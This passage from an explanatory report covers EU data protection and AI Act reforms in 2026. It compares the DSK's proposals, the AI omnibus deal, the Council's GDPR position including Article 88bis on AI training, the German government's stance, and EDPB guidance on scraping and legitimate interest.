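A month after the joint opinion, the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) proposed its own reforms in a resolution of 10 March 2026. It calls the GDPR a success and wants to leave the basic principles and general legal bases in Articles 5 and 6 largely unchanged. It thinks lawmakers should change definitions only where there is a real and well-founded need for clarification. It sees such a need for biometric data, which have special protection when companies use them to identify people. A photograph is not biometric data in itself but can become so when somebody runs facial recognition on it, and the DSK would add examples to the law to make this clearer.

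Several of its other proposals would make life easier for companies or for the authorities themselves:

- Opticians and insurers could process the health data they need for everyday contracts under a new, narrow exception in Article 9.
- Companies could limit any part of their answer to an access request to protect other people's rights. At present, the GDPR expressly provides for this only when they hand over copies.
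- Organisations would no longer have to report the contact details of their data protection officers to the authorities.
- The authorities would have more freedom to decide whether and how to pursue a complaint that raises no fundamental issue, if the person can take action without them.

The last proposal would reduce protection in some cases, and the DSK justifies it by citing the sharp rise in complaints across the EU. The BfDI alone received about 2,500 formal complaints in 2023 and more than 5,300 in 2025.

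The resolution is stricter on children. The DSK would ban advertising based on children's personality or user profiles and, in principle, no longer let children consent to the use of sensitive data or to fully automated decisions. When adults object to the use of data from their childhood, companies would have to consider the age of the data. For AI, the DSK repeats its demand for specific legal bases but does not explain where these would go if Article 6 is to stay as it is.

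The DSK's most ambitious proposal would require manufacturers and providers of hardware and software to comply with the data protection principles themselves. The GDPR currently places its duties on those who use a product to process data, such as a medical practice or a small firm, even if they have no influence on how the product works. The proposal follows the model of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Manufacturers and providers would also have to supply much of the information their customers need for their records and risk assessments. A hospital that buys software that replaces patients' names with codes could then demand proof from the manufacturer that it does this properly.

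The Bundesrat also wants to make manufacturers responsible. The Commission replied that any changes beyond its targeted amendments would first require further deliberation and assessment. Specht-Riemenschneider had asked for the same before any change to the definition of personal data.

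## What did they say about the AI Act changes, and what have lawmakers decided?

Lawmakers passed the AI omnibus in under eight months because the AI Act's main obligations would otherwise have taken effect in August 2026. They are still negotiating the data omnibus. In the spring of 2026, the member states removed the Commission's article on AI training and its new definition of personal data, but they restored the article in the autumn.

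### The AI omnibus

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must manage risks, document how the system works and check the quality of its training data. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). The Commission wanted to delay them until technical standards were available, but no later than December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

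Four other proposals had more to do with data protection:

- Providers of high-risk systems may already use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Without data on disability, for example, a developer can hardly find out whether its recruitment software puts disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The Commission wanted to extend this permission to other AI systems and models.
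- Some providers conclude that their system poses no high risk although it belongs to a high-risk category. They have to enter it in a public EU database, and the Commission wanted to drop this duty.
- Companies have to make sure that their staff know enough about the AI they use. Under the proposal, the Commission and the member states would merely have encouraged this.
- The AI Office, a department of the Commission, would supervise more AI systems itself, including those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

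The EDPB and the EDPS gave a separate joint opinion on these plans in January 2026. They supported simpler implementation of the AI Act but called for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, they also backed EU-level regulatory sandboxes, provided the law defines the role and powers of the data protection authorities. None of these changes deals with the power imbalance between platforms and users, so Specht-Riemenschneider's complaint that the package does not address it applies to the AI omnibus too.

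Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, as Matheson's *Provisional agreement reached on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) reports. According to Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* (2026), Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and the Irish minister Thomas Byrne signed it for the Council on 8 July.

The Commission got its later deadlines for high-risk systems and a stronger AI Office. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *Ireland's digital moment*, also mentions simpler documentation for smaller firms and a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. The Council had wanted a purely voluntary rule on staff training, while Parliament had wanted a more detailed duty. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as a binding obligation of means, so companies must take measures to support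 their staff's knowledge but don't have to guarantee that they work. This is weaker than the original duty but stronger than what the Commission proposed.

### Enforcing the AI Act and the GDPR together

Recruitment software can fall under both the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act, which works like a product safety law, covers whether the software is safe to sell, while the GDPR covers whether the developer was allowed to train it on old job applications. If different authorities supervise the two laws, they may reach conflicting decisions about the same product.

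Specht-Riemenschneider addressed this problem in the BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), a written statement for a Bundestag hearing on 23 March on the German bill to implement the AI Act. The bill gives most of the supervision to the Federal Network Agency, the regulator for telecommunications and energy. She relied on the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on Meta and the German competition authority. Under that judgment, an authority that encounters data protection questions in its own proceedings must coordinate with the data protection authority. If in doubt, it must clarify whether it has to wait for that authority's decision.

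She wanted the bill to turn this general duty into a procedure. The data protection authorities would write binding guidelines, which the AI supervisors would apply in simple cases. In complex cases, the AI supervisors would have to obtain the data protection authority's assessment and take it into account. The judgment requires cooperation but not this procedure, so lawmakers could choose a looser arrangement.

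She also asked for clarification that data protection authorities are responsible for interpreting the AI Act's rule on using sensitive data to detect bias. The EDPB and the EDPS had claimed the same competence in their January opinion. She objected to a remark in the government's explanatory notes that data protection authorities have no experience with product regulation, calling it a problematic generalisation. She pointed out that the AI Act uses their high degree of independence as the benchmark in especially sensitive areas.

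### How the AI article came back

Cyprus held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2026, and the first compromise text on the GDPR deleted the new definition of personal data and Article 41a, which would have let the Commission set criteria for pseudonymised data. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported that the text also restored stricter safeguards. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletions in March but recommended rejecting the whole proposal.

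The member states also opposed Article 88c in a second compromise of 15 April. Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. At that point, the Council's draft matched the February joint opinion on both the definition and Article 88c.

In a revised proposal, the Council's Cypriot presidency said the exception for sensitive data should not cover data that developers collect through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Users often tell chatbots about their illnesses, so this would have excluded one of the most obvious sources of health data.

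Ireland took over the presidency in July. Its compromise text of 3 September, which Politico leaked, restored the article on AI training as Article 88bis. *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training* (Dachwitz, 2026) cites a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report that Germany had pushed for the article because it could help European AI companies.

The privacy organisation noyb criticised the leaked text on 21 September. In noyb's *KI* (2026), its chairman Max Schrems called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. He said the proposed article would put the interests of AI companies above the fundamental right to data protection, even for people who had never been their customers and for posts from decades ago. He also complained that the article did not distinguish between purposes and could cover AI for manipulation, disinformation or killer drones.

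The argument about purposes resembles Specht-Riemenschneider's demand that the law treat training for the common good differently from commercial training. Schrems's examples are less convincing, because a company can rely on legitimate interest only if that interest is lawful. Article 88bis would not legalize manipulation that another law forbids. But many lawful uses of AI do not serve the common good, and for those the article would indeed leave everything to the weighing of interests.

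### The Council's position and the authorities' demands

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. The German authorities and the European boards had made their demands months earlier, in response to the Commission's proposal. The table compares these demands with the Council's text.

| Issue | What the authorities asked for | What the Council wants |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI training | EDPB and EDPS: no special article. DSK: new legal bases for AI, with conditions and prohibitions | Article 88bis, which relies on legitimate interest |
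| Sensitive data in training sets | EDPB and EDPS: a clearer scope and stronger safeguards. DSK: specific rules that also cover sensitive data | An exception for incidental leftovers, with a duty to delete them |
| Definition of personal data | EDPB and EDPS: reject the Commission's version. DSK: change definitions only where necessary | The present definition, plus a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
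| Data subject rights | DSK: tell people when AI processes their data, and protect them equally well where erasure is impractical | A right to object to any AI processing, and easier refusal of some access requests |

On AI training, the Council followed neither the European boards nor the DSK. After the vote, noyb's *AI* (2026) again argued that companies would automatically have an overriding interest. Cornelißen argues that developers would still have to weigh their interest against the rights of the people concerned, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f). That reading is more plausible, since the weighing is part of that legal basis. Still, a court might take a special article on AI as a sign that lawmakers wanted developers to win more often.

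noyb is on firmer ground when it criticises the safeguards. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object. The Council refers to the existing right in Article 21, under which people have to give reasons, and to the general duty to take technical and organisational measures. noyb argues that both would apply without the new article. This is true where a developer relies on legitimate interest. But Cornelißen reports that the Council would extend the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, so people could also object where a company claims to need their data for a contract.

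The brother whose depression a developer found in a forum post would therefore have to justify his objection again. He would have good reasons, but would first need to learn about the data set. If the developer found the passage on its own, it would have to delete it. According to Cornelißen, the developer could keep the passage only if deletion was technically impossible, and would then have to block it from outputs and withhold it from third parties. The Commission would also have excused developers from deletion if it required disproportionate effort.

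The authorities got more of what they wanted on the definition. Under the Council's Article 25a, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that party passes the data to someone who can, it is processing personal data again. This is the Court's rule on transfers, which the Commission's draft left out. In the example of the hospital letters, the AI developer could no longer claim that the GDPR did not apply if it sold them to an insurer. Companies that process data on someone else's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR. The Council also wants the EDPB, not the Commission, to explain how pseudonymisation and anonymisation should work in practice.

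Companies could also more easily refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive, though Cornelißen notes that the Council's press release does not specify how much more easily. The DSK had proposed some relief on access requests, but only to protect other people's rights. The DSK also demanded that companies tell people about AI processing, which would add a duty. noyb finds that Article 88bis requires no substantive safeguards beyond those in the GDPR.

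### The German government's position

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia, but noyb says the Council approved the AI article with German support. Both can be true because the German government had supported the AI article and, as far as its reasons are known, objected to other parts of the package.

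One of these was the protection of trade secrets. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Germany among several member states that wanted to strengthen it. The issue arises mainly under the Data Act, which requires manufacturers of connected products to share data with users and other companies. According to Rudl, Germany had also wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand. Specht-Riemenschneider had made the same request.

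The German government and the DSK differed on data subject rights in AI. noyb published the government's drafting comments and says they would severely restrict people's rights to get information from AI companies and have false data corrected. It says the government also wanted to cut back the right to erasure. noyb opposes the reform and describes the comments in the harshest terms, so the gap on correction and erasure may be smaller than it suggests. The DSK also accepts limits on these two rights where a developer would have to retrain a whole model, though it wants equally effective protection in return. On information, the government and the DSK want opposite things, because the DSK would require companies to tell people more about AI.

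The German government and Specht-Riemenschneider also had different priorities on cookies. She favoured services that manage consent for users. Germany and France opposed the Commission's plan for automatic browser signals because they feared it would harm the European economy, and the Council dropped the plan. The Council would still require websites to let visitors refuse with one click and to wait four months before asking again. The German government considered three months enough and wanted exceptions that would let websites ask sooner.

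### The case for the Council's text

Helen McEntee, the Irish minister for foreign affairs and trade, said the agreement would simplify the EU's digital rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Supporters of the AI article hope it will settle a legal dispute. Companies already train AI on the basis of legitimate interest, and a written rule would reduce the risk that a court later rejects that basis altogether.

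Bitkom's survey *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), published on 24 September, found that nine in ten German companies called for a reform of the GDPR and of data protection supervision, and that data protection hindered the use of AI in half of them. These figures show widespread frustration, but they are weak evidence for Article 88bis. The companies complained most about documentation duties, and under the article they would still have to carry out and document the weighing of interests.

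By contrast, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports an Irish survey in which 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from a single sector. The question may also have led some respondents to think that consent is always required today, although organisations can already rely on legitimate interest instead.

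noyb doubts that European companies would benefit most, because large American platforms have far more data and capital. That is a serious objection to the German government's economic argument. On the other hand, small firms can least afford years of litigation over a legal basis, so greater certainty may be worth more to them. The Council wants the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies.

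Some critics think the Council has changed too little. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026) reports that the Austrian government demanded more ambition before the vote, including better protection of trade secrets and easier use of non-personal product data for AI. An earlier commentary, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), criticised the June compromise for moving much of the reform into non-binding recitals and EDPB guidance while expanding the EDPB's powers. The Council has since restored the AI article, but its position still relies on the EDPB to explain pseudonymisation. That is a drawback for critics who consider the authorities too strict, but the authorities had objected to the Commission taking on this task.

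### Parliament and the law in the meantime

Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the data omnibus and published a joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards for data subject rights and automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. The joint draft is a starting point for amendments. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin.

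The current GDPR applies until lawmakers agree, and the EDPB has been explaining what the law requires of AI developers. In July it published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation. The draft recommends that developers define precisely what they collect, filter out certain kinds of data and exclude websites that clearly object to scraping. It also confirms that developers may not have to notify every person individually.

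On 10 November, three weeks after the Council's decision, the EDPB adopted the final version of *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), its general guidance on legitimate interest. Under the guidelines, companies should neither treat this legal basis as a last resort nor choose it automatically because it seems less demanding than the others. They also have to document the three-step test.

The scraping guidelines answer some of the questions that the DSK wanted lawmakers to settle, such as how developers should treat a site's refusal to allow scraping. But they apply only to private organisations and cannot create a new legal basis, so they do not help public bodies such as the Federal Employment Agency.
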